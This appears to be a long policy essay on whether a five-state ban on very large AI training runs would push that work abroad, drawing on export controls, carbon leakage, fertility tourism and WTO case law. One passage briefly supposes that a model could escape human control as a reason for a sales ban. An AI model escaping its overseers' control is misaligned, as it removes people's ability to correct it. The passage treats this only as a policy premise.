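Some European technology companies have moved their headquarters abroad. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness counted 147 companies founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of a billion dollars. Forty of them had moved, most to the United States. Draghi stressed both regulation and the shortage of European funding for growing companies. The moves came before the AI Act, so it can't explain them.

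Firms threaten to leave more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened several offices in the EU. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California because officials there might block its conversion into a more conventional company. OpenAI denied having such plans. The following month California's attorney general accepted the conversion on terms that included a commitment by OpenAI to stay in the state.

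Companies have a reason to threaten to leave, because threats are easy to make and may soften a rule. OpenAI's threat to leave California may have strengthened its position, although the attorney general still obtained concessions on safety and on control by the company's non-profit parent. A threat that a company never carries out is poor evidence of what it would do if the rule stayed.

Surveys of founders have a similar weakness. In 2022 the German initiative appliedAI asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft AI Act, and 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. The question combined two different responses, and founders who disliked the draft were answering while lawmakers could still change it. Nobody has published how many of the 16% left.

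#### Staff

Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, after its chief executive, Elon Musk, quarrelled with Californian officials over pandemic restrictions. Two years later it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California. Moving the company's headquarters had been easier than getting the same access to engineers elsewhere.

AI laboratories also open offices where researchers already work. OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office in 2024 and opened an office in the same city. No published study measures how many AI researchers have moved countries because of an AI rule, and it would be hard to separate the rule's effect from the effects of pay, visas and a wish to work with particular colleagues.

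#### Sales

Companies' best-documented response to European rules is to withhold products. Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss database of digital regulation, found that national AI rules diverge even when governments share the same principles. They warned that companies may avoid whole markets because of compliance costs, and gave examples from 2024. Meta had delayed its AI tools in the EU over regulatory concerns, Apple was keeping its AI features out of Europe because of competition law, and OpenAI had left China.

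The two European delays lasted less than a year. Meta introduced a limited version of its assistant in 41 European countries in March 2025, and Apple's main AI features reached European iPhones at about the same time. Apple also withheld live translation through its earphones from the EU in September 2025 and released it there that December. Meta has placed stricter limits on the weights of some models. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the EU to use the model directly.

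Apple and Meta blamed European rules for their product delays. The rules probably did cause some of the delay, since both companies released the products earlier elsewhere. But both companies were also campaigning to weaken the rules, and in September 2025 Apple asked the EU to repeal the competition law it blamed. A delayed product helps that campaign, and outsiders can't tell how much of a delay was legally necessary. The OpenAI example is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI had never officially offered its service in China and was acting amid American security concerns, not just in response to Chinese AI rules.

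Italy provides evidence from an actual ban. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. To keep the Italian market, OpenAI added new privacy notices and age checks, and the service returned four weeks after the block. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used the coding site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made much more use of tools that hide a user's location, and many users got round the ban within days.

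### Where data centres go

A developer planning a large training run needs chips, electricity, permits and money in the same place. The price of electricity has little effect on the total cost. The run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 300 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $24 million at 8 cents each. Renting the chips at $3 per chip-hour costs about $650 million. Halving the electricity price would save about $12 million, less than 2% of the rent.

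Whether the grid can supply 140 megawatts, and how soon, matters more. A developer may wait years for a connection in a crowded area, leaving expensive chips idle or giving a competitor time to catch up. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, lists land and electricity among the attractions that brought billions of dollars in pledged American and Chinese investment to the region.

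Singapore is a rare case of a near-total stop on new computing in one place. The government largely stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and it began accepting applications again in 2022 under strict conditions. Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state a few kilometres away across a narrow strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021 and several hundred within about four years. Chinese demand and cheap land also contributed, so the pause does not account for all of this growth.

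Data centre financing also affects how easily developers can move their computing. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that the largest American cloud companies built 48% of live data centre capacity in the United States for their own use. In the ASEAN countries of South-east Asia, users built only 16% for themselves. Private equity firms, regional conglomerates and China-linked companies own the rest and rent out space in it. They financed it mostly with bank loans. A developer from abroad can therefore rent an existing site, which is much quicker than building one.

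### How Chinese laboratories used chips they could not import

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules several times afterwards. Since November 2023, exports to companies with a Chinese parent have needed a licence wherever the subsidiary is (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026), so Chinese companies could not avoid the rules simply by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips.

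The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that controls exports, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent their computing power to a laboratory in Beijing.

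Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how widely Chinese firms came to use Nvidia chips in other countries. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in South-east Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan. Chinese customers often signed contracts for five to seven years. Some may also have rented chips in the United States. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* relays a report that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle.

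These companies moved their computing abroad, while their headquarters, most of their engineers and many of their customers stayed in China. Renting remote computing meant accepting limited allocations, slower connections and sometimes a queue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. But the available Chinese chips were much slower. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading models, from Huawei and Cambricon, 55% to 75% below that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

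There is no full public record of the rentals. Garcia Herrero estimates, from known owners and tenants, that 32% of live data centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027.

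The 23% includes some work that Chinese companies would probably have done abroad even without the export controls, for example to serve foreign customers, so it is not a leakage rate. It does show that the move was large and took only a few years.

#### The American rule of November 2026

The United States spent much of 2026 preparing a response. In August, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* described a BIS review of the countries where Chinese companies rented computing power. By 12 November Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more before new restrictions arrived, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

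The new rule took effect a week later, on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

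Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is also the figure used below for INF Tech's chips.

| Chips | Approximate total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
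|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's 2,300 in Indonesia | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's 15,000 in Japan | 540 million | 45 |
| 100,000 H100s, for the run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 1.6 billion | 130 |

It would take 760 H100s about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed earlier for the five states' inspectors. A company that stayed below the threshold could adapt existing models but not train a very large one.

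An owner who bought chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold may also need a licence. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. That would be awkward for one large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange results, but less so for answering users' questions. Tan also warned that customers can hide behind shell companies.

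Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. The rule controls chip exports, and Tan had noted in May that a sale to a company operating inside the country is not an export. He expected Chinese companies to consider renting there if Washington restricted only foreign data centres. They may hesitate, because American intelligence agencies can more easily see what they do there.

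#### The first weeks

Companies that rent out chips felt the effect first. The hourly rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing the Liquid Compute index. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were looking for American customers. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told its partners in the region of a temporary halt to shipments.

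The effect on the laboratories is less certain. The Business Times quotes unnamed people who say that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another laboratory, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. But Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had made it harder to train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a practice called distillation.

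These people may have had reasons to exaggerate. A laboratory that is behind schedule would rather blame Washington than its own engineers, and predicting harm might encourage Beijing to demand that the rule be withdrawn. Z.AI also found a partial substitute for the chips. On 23 November it released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, losing access to chips pushed at least one company towards more efficient training, which makes limits on computing less effective.

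### Fertility treatment and embryo research

Carbon prices and privacy rules let a company continue if it pays or adapts. Some countries forbid certain fertility treatments altogether, so the movement of patients is better evidence of how people respond to a ban.

Italy prohibited the use of donated eggs and sperm in 2004, and Germany prohibits egg donation. Françoise Shenfield and colleagues asked 46 clinics in six European countries, including Spain, Belgium and the Czech Republic, to survey patients from abroad for one month, and the clinics collected 1,230 forms. Italians made up 32% of the patients and Germans 14%. About 71% of the Italians and 80% of the Germans gave legal restrictions at home as a reason for travelling. The researchers estimated that foreign patients underwent at least 24,000 courses of treatment a year in the six countries.

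The survey shows that many people crossed a border because of a ban, but the share of those affected who did so could have been 10% or 80%, because the survey did not include couples who gave up or could not afford the journey.

Scientific projects have crossed borders too. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering any trial that would create babies from genetically modified embryos. In 2016 a team led by John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. The team had made the embryo in New York and placed it in the mother's womb in Mexico. They moved only the step that most needed a permissive country, much as Chinese laboratories moved their computing abroad and kept their engineers at home. In 2017 the regulator told Zhang that he needed its permission even to make such embryos in the US and export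 them.

A milder American restriction caused less lasting displacement. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells but did not ban the research. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared publications and citations in this field and similar ones. American work fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at leading universities and those with foreign partners drove the recovery. They could continue without emigrating because private funding and collaboration were still legal.

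### From costly rules to a ban

The low leakage rates under Europe's carbon market should not reassure the five states. A cement company could stay by buying allowances, and often received them free. A company that wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations can't pay to exceed the limit, so it must give up the run or move it elsewhere. The five could still pay the company to keep its smaller runs in the region, but they would have to offer more than the larger model is worth to it.

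The finding that companies seldom abandon existing plants applies better, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A data centre in the five states would remain useful for smaller training runs and for operating finished models, so its owner would have little reason to close it, but the next large run would begin in another country. Statistics on closures and headquarters could therefore show no relocation even if all of the banned activity had moved abroad.

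Cases where companies withheld products are better evidence about a ban on sales than about a ban on training. Meta and Apple adapted or waited because the EU is a large market, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to return to Italy. These cases don't suggest that a company would cancel a training run to comply with a small region's ban, particularly if it could still sell the resulting model there.

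The moves by Chinese laboratories and by developers from Singapore to Johor are the closest parallels to a ban on training. In both cases, a restriction blocked access to computing in one place, a nearby country welcomed the business, and people could use the machines remotely. The Chinese companies had an unusually strong motive because their government and investors wanted them to catch up with American rivals. But a company close to the frontier would also have a strong motive, and 145 other parties would allow its training run. For training between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, it is therefore more cautious for the five to assume a leakage rate near 100% than the 14% from the carbon models, even if almost none of the engineers leave.

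## How a regional ban can reach developers outside the region

A company that moves its training run out of the five states may still want to sell to their citizens, hire their engineers, raise money from their investors or buy machines that only they supply. Each of these gives those states some influence over a developer they can no longer inspect. But trade law limits how they may use that influence, and a larger country may retaliate.

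### Access to customers

A ban on sale or use applies wherever the developer sits, as the EU's AI Act does. A foreign developer can then leave the market, make a separate version for it, or change its product everywhere. Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that EU rules often spread because companies change their products everywhere. Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies can't afford to lose it.
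- The regulator has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- Voters and politicians in the region prefer strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily leave. Consumers seldom emigrate because of a product rule, whereas capital may.
- Companies find a single worldwide standard cheaper or more practical than several.

The five states do not meet the first condition. The fifth condition is a problem even for the EU. The table illustrates this problem with invented figures for what each response would cost a company, in billions of dollars. The cost of a separate version includes sales lost because that version is worse.

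| Rule | Leave the region | Make a separate version | Change everywhere | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU requires a filter against illegal images | 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Change everywhere |
| The five ban sales of models trained above 10²⁶ operations | 1 | 0.3 | 30 | Separate version |
| The EU bans the same sales | 10 | 3 | 30 | Separate version |

If a region requires a filter, an AI company can easily apply it worldwide. But a company that obeyed a region's training limit everywhere would have to give up its best model. It would rather offer the region a smaller model, which most AI companies already have. A regional ban on selling the largest models would therefore keep them out of the region without stopping companies from building them elsewhere.

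Companies can also mix these responses. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, its developer, xAI, stopped Grok's account on X from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. That restriction applied worldwide, but xAI blocked the generation of some similar images only in countries where they were illegal.

#### Has the AI Act spread?

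*The Brussels Effect* mostly concerned older rules, such as those on chemicals and privacy. For AI, the evidence by 2026 was limited and mixed. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements spread through firms that follow the strictest rules in every market, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Act has an influence like the GDPR's. Neither paper measures how many firms changed a product outside Europe.

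*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers around the world used the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy documents. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. Privacy policies are more likely to reflect a privacy law than an AI law, so this is stronger evidence that the GDPR influenced providers than that the AI Act did not. Many of the AI Act's duties also did not yet apply.

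Other governments have copied parts of the EU AI Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts duties on "high-impact" systems but has no list of banned practices. Kazakhstan's, signed in November 2025, bans several practices that the EU also bans, including social scoring. According to *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025), copying can start with exporters: Guatemalan companies that already meet EU rules in order to export will probably lobby for the same rules at home, so that their local competitors bear the same costs.

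Some critics of this kind of influence, cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, warn that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms and weaker enforcement. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating companies' compliance as proof that the rules deserve to govern everyone. A company's decision to adapt its product to keep European customers shows that those customers are valuable, but it is little evidence that people elsewhere accept the rule.

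A ban on sales is also hard to enforce against a company with no presence in the region. Clearview AI, the American company with the database of faces, has no office in the EU, and European authorities have struggled to collect their fines. Against such a company, the five would have to act through businesses within their reach, for example by ordering app stores to remove the product or banks to block payments.

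### Citizens, companies and money

International law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad. In 2024, Italy used this power to make it a crime for Italians to have a child through a surrogate mother, even in countries where surrogacy is legal. Offenders risk up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €1 million. The five could likewise forbid their citizens to work on a training run above 10²⁶ operations anywhere in the world.

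The United States has used a similar restriction to affect companies abroad. In October 2022 it barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and some Chinese toolmakers took American employees off the affected work. The rule worked quickly because the engineers wanted to keep their citizenship and the companies wanted to keep their American business.

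Germany, by contrast, narrowed the reach of its law. Its 2002 law on embryonic stem cells had left German scientists afraid of prosecution for joining projects abroad that used newer cells. In 2008 parliament limited the penalties to work done in Germany, partly so that researchers could collaborate internationally. The five would face the same complaint from universities if their ban covered ordinary research exchanges.

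Duties on nationals have other limits:

- The five can't send police into another country without its consent, and a country where the work is legal will usually refuse to extradite the engineer.
- They may punish the banned work, but human rights law protects a person's right to leave.
- A company generally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. If an American parent company closes its subsidiary in the five and continues the project in California, no company from the region is doing anything.

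#### Investment and exports

A ban on financing can reach developers outside the region even if they employ nobody from it. Since January 2025 the United States has prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. A regional ban could copy this approach with its own threshold. Belgium and several other members of the cluster munition treaty already prohibit investment in companies that make those weapons.

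Developers refused by one investor can look for another, so a regional ban on financing them has little effect unless the region has major investors. Norway's oil fund, one of the world's largest investors, owns about 1.5% of all listed shares. But withholding investment is expensive. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government rewrote the guidelines, partly because ministers feared that the fund would have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

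The five could also forbid their companies to export what they ban at home, which the AI Act does not do. An export ban would be hard to enforce for software, but much easier for a machine the size of a bus.

### The supply of AI chips

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. A few companies dominate several steps of production, and a bloc that included their home countries would have far more influence than its share of the world's customers alone would give it.

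| Country or territory | What its companies supply |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML makes the world's only commercial machines for printing the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines, from Zeiss and Trumpf |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings, silicon wafers, and machines for coating wafers and inspecting printing masks |
| Taiwan | Most manufacturing of advanced AI chips, by TSMC |
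| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| United States | The leading chip designs, design software, and many of the machines in a chip factory |

If South Korea withheld memory chips, production of new AI chips would fall sharply as soon as stocks ran out. Refusing to sell EUV machines would work more slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they already had. A bloc that included the Netherlands could speed this up by also withholding spare parts and maintenance.

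A supply ban would not disable chips that developers already own. A single large data centre can hold more than the 100,000 chips needed for the run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the ban would come too late to prevent runs of that size, but it could slow the move to much larger ones.

A bloc that uses export controls as leverage should expect that leverage to weaken over time. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. This has held back Chinese chipmakers, but it has also given China a strong reason to develop the technology itself. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a working EUV prototype, which had not yet produced usable chips.

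Countries in a regional ban would also depend on countries outside it. ASML's machines contain light sources made in California, so the United States could stop Dutch sales to a third country or deny ASML the parts. China can retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned that they would soon run out of simple but essential chips.

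World trade rules prohibit restrictions on exports of goods, with some exceptions. In 2014 China lost a case over its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China said the quotas conserved a scarce resource, but the judges found that they served its industrial policy and were not matched by even-handed limits on use at home. The five would therefore be in a stronger position if they also banned large training runs at home, because cutting off a rival's supply of chips while using the same chips for their own large runs would look like protectionism.

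### Trade measures against countries that stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, put countries that did not join at a disadvantage in trade. Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from those countries, and later exports to them. They also agreed to ban imports from those countries of certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to give no new subsidies or export credits for equipment that those countries could use to make the chemicals. A country that had not joined could avoid the trade bans by showing that it followed the protocol's limits.

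These measures made relocation pointless for a manufacturer that wanted to export, because a factory in a country outside the protocol lost access to the markets of all the parties. South Korea joined in 1992, and many scholars attribute its decision partly to fear for its exports. Every UN member has now joined, though the threat of lost trade was not the only reason. Poorer countries also received money and ten extra years to meet the limits, and companies had found substitutes for the chemicals.

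The protocol also had a large coalition from the start, because it could take effect only after countries that together used two thirds of the chemicals had ratified it. A bloc with two thirds of the world's AI market would have similar power, but five small countries that refused to trade with everyone else would mostly isolate themselves.

The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not recognise the products. A ban on everything made with the help of a prohibited AI model would be even less feasible, as it could cover films, medicines and most software.

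#### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU uses a charge instead of a ban to deal with carbon leakage. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to what European producers pay. They may subtract any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it phases out its free allowances.

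Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a carbon price of €80 a tonne, the importer would owe €160,000, or €100,000 if the producer had already paid €30 a tonne at home. Moving the steelworks abroad therefore no longer lets the company avoid the carbon price on steel it sells in Europe.

In the economic models that Branger and Quirion combined, a border charge cut the average leakage rate from 14% to 6%. Some leakage remains partly because a charge on imports doesn't help European steelmakers compete with untaxed rivals in other markets. The five states' developers would have the same problem.

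A ban sets no price that a border charge could match. The five would instead have to demand proof of how much computation went into each imported model. Inspectors can check a steelmaker's fuel bills and chimneys, but for a model trained abroad, the five would depend on the developer's own records unless the government of the developer's country let inspectors in.

The carbon charge has also drawn opposition from other countries. Russia brought a WTO complaint against it in 2025, and according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*, the United States is considering whether the charge and plans to extend it harm American producers.

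### What world trade law requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members. Its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A robot with an AI model inside is a good. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine treats AI provided over the internet as a service but notes that it is unsettled which agreement covers products that companies can sell in either form. The EU considers them covered by GATS.

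#### Equal treatment and technical rules

Members may not favour one member's goods or services over another's. They must also treat imported goods no worse than their own, and do the same for foreign services where they have promised to. These duties apply to products that are "like" each other, which depends largely on whether they compete. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ may do many of the same jobs, so judges could find them alike. If most foreign models exceeded the five's limit and all of the five's own models stayed below it, the ban could count as discrimination even though it never mentioned nationality.

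The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade sets further requirements for mandatory rules on the characteristics of goods or related production methods. These rules must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Governments must also base them on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for that aim.

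A robot exporter could argue that the global treaty's limit of 10²⁷ is an international standard that the five must follow. The five could reply that a treaty's minimum restriction is not a technical standard and would not give them the level of safety they have chosen. The AI treaty could remove the doubt by stating that its limit is not a standard for this purpose.

#### Morals, health and security

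A ban that breaks the main rules can still be lawful under an exception. Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect public morals or human life and health, and the services agreement also covers public order. Sekine considers necessity the biggest hurdle for the AI Act. Judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive measure would achieve as much. Even a necessary measure does not qualify if the government applies it with arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or uses it to disguise protectionism.

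Apart from special cases such as military supplies and nuclear materials, the security exceptions cover only action in war or another "emergency in international relations". Sekine doubts that the AI Act would qualify in peacetime, because one panel of WTO judges required something like armed conflict, a crisis or heightened tension. A later panel left room for non-military emergencies. The five could rely on that if an AI system had already caused an international crisis, but a forecast of one would probably not be enough. A binding order from the UN Security Council would give them a separate defence.

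Newer trade agreements add few rules on AI. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found only five agreements with provisions dedicated to AI. These provisions are about 150 to 350 words long and are mostly promises to cooperate. Some agreements also forbid governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale. If the countries imposing the ban joined one of these, they would need an exception to inspect a foreign developer's code.

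### Three WTO cases

#### Genetically modified crops

In *EC–Biotech* (2006), the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops. The EU had in practice stopped approving new ones between 1999 and 2003, and six member states had banned crops that the EU had already approved. The panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay and that the national bans did not rest on proper risk assessments, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe.

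The EU had also relied on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that allows countries to restrict such crops when the science is uncertain. None of the three complainants was a party to it. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account. It read the Vienna Convention's rule on interpreting one treaty in light of others as covering only rules that apply between all parties to the treaty being interpreted, in this case all WTO members. Koskenniemi objected that hardly any two treaties have identical members, so this reading would isolate WTO law from most other treaties.

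If other judges followed the panel, the regional agreement among the five would carry little weight in a dispute with an exporting country outside it. Even the global AI treaty might not count unless every WTO member had joined. The panel did not decide whether a treaty would count if all the countries in the dispute belonged to it. The five would also need a serious written assessment of the risks, since judges are unlikely to accept a ban based on general unease.

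#### Online gambling

In *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from offering online bets. The United States had promised, apparently by accident, to open its market for gambling services. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the ban broke this promise because it amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, but the American defence partly failed because another American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

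The five should therefore check their trade commitments on computer services before they adopt a ban. A WTO member can withdraw such a commitment if it offers compensation, as the United States later did for gambling. The horse-racing problem in that case shows the risk of exempting the region's own companies or national laboratories from a ban on large models.

#### Seal products

Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on selling seal products in *EC–Seal Products* (2014). The EU had adopted the ban because many Europeans found commercial seal hunting cruel, and it made exceptions, including one for products from Inuit hunts. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But it found that the EU had applied the Inuit exception unfairly, since in practice Greenland benefited far more than Canada. The EU tightened its exceptions in 2015 and kept the ban.

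The seal ban case helps the five most, because it concerned products that were harmless to the buyer. A region may sometimes refuse a product because of how someone made it in another country. The Appellate Body did not settle how far that principle applies when the conduct happens entirely abroad. It also held that the ban was not a technical regulation, because rules about who hunted an animal and why do not describe the product's characteristics. A limit on training compute might fall outside the technical barriers agreement for a similar reason, though it is closer to a production method.

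### A complaint against the five states

Suppose a company lawfully trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a country that belongs to the global AI treaty, and sells subscriptions to the model over the internet. The five ban the sale of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the exporting country complains to the WTO.

The case would probably begin with the five's promises on services. If they had promised open access for computer services, the exporting country would argue that the ban is a quota of zero, as in the gambling case. The five would answer that the company may sell any smaller model, so the ban regulates the quality of a service, not the number of suppliers. That argument is reasonable, but the Appellate Body has already treated a ban on one means of supply as a quota. If the five had made no such promise, the exporting country would lose most of its case.

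They would then have to show that the ban was necessary, which would depend largely on the reason they gave. If they wanted to prevent people in the region from using the model to make weapons or attack power grids, a ban on access would clearly contribute to that aim. The exporting country could propose safety tests and filters as a less restrictive alternative. The five would need evidence that such measures miss dangerous abilities or that users can get round them.

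If the five countries feared that the model would escape human control, their case would be harder to make. The model exists in the exporting country whether or not their citizens subscribe to it, so the exporting country would argue that the ban protects nobody. The five could reply that lost sales discourage developers from building the next large model, but losing five small markets would discourage them only slightly. The five could avoid this problem by objecting on moral grounds that they refuse to profit from reckless development, but they would need to show that their public really held that view and that the ban applied equally to their own companies.

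A clause in the global treaty allowing stricter regional limits would help the five politically. It might also affect how WTO judges interpret trade rules, since both sides belong to the treaty. But it would not settle the dispute, because the judges apply WTO law, and a right to adopt a limit at home does not automatically include a right to block imports. The treaty's drafters could reduce the risk by stating that parties may also refuse products made above a regional limit.

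On these facts, a ban aimed at dangerous uses would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a sales ban aimed only at loss of control would be much more vulnerable.

### When nobody can hear the appeal

A WTO ruling against a regional ban might not matter much at first. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling then has no binding force because the appeal can't be heard. More than fifty WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not.

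The ability to delay rulings helps small countries less than they might expect. The five could delay a ruling against their ban, but a larger country could also delay a ruling against its retaliatory tariffs on them. Even a final victory may do little for a small state. In the gambling dispute, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year, but Antigua and Barbuda has never done so.

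#### American threats over European rules

The United States has threatened several times to retaliate over Europe's digital rules without going through the WTO. In August 2025 President Trump said countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory would face new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. A bloc that hopes to use chips as leverage could therefore lose its own access to them.

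That December, American officials refused to lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its technology rules (Bloomberg, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules*, 2025). The US Trade Representative's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that might be affected, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). The threat also covered other countries that pursue "an EU-style strategy", so the five could not assume that their small size would protect them.

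The dispute grew in July 2026, when the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Trump said the fines would be "entirely reversed" and announced an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that Washington finds unreasonable or discriminatory (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The trade specialist Yan Guangpu pointed out that such tariffs may fall on European exporters with no connection to technology (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). If the five banned large models, their farmers or carmakers could face similar tariffs.

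These disputes concerned competition law, online content and digital taxes, and none was mainly about the AI Act's bans. In November 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods over a separate complaint about excess manufacturing (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The US government might see a ban on the most advanced American models as a greater threat than any of these rules.

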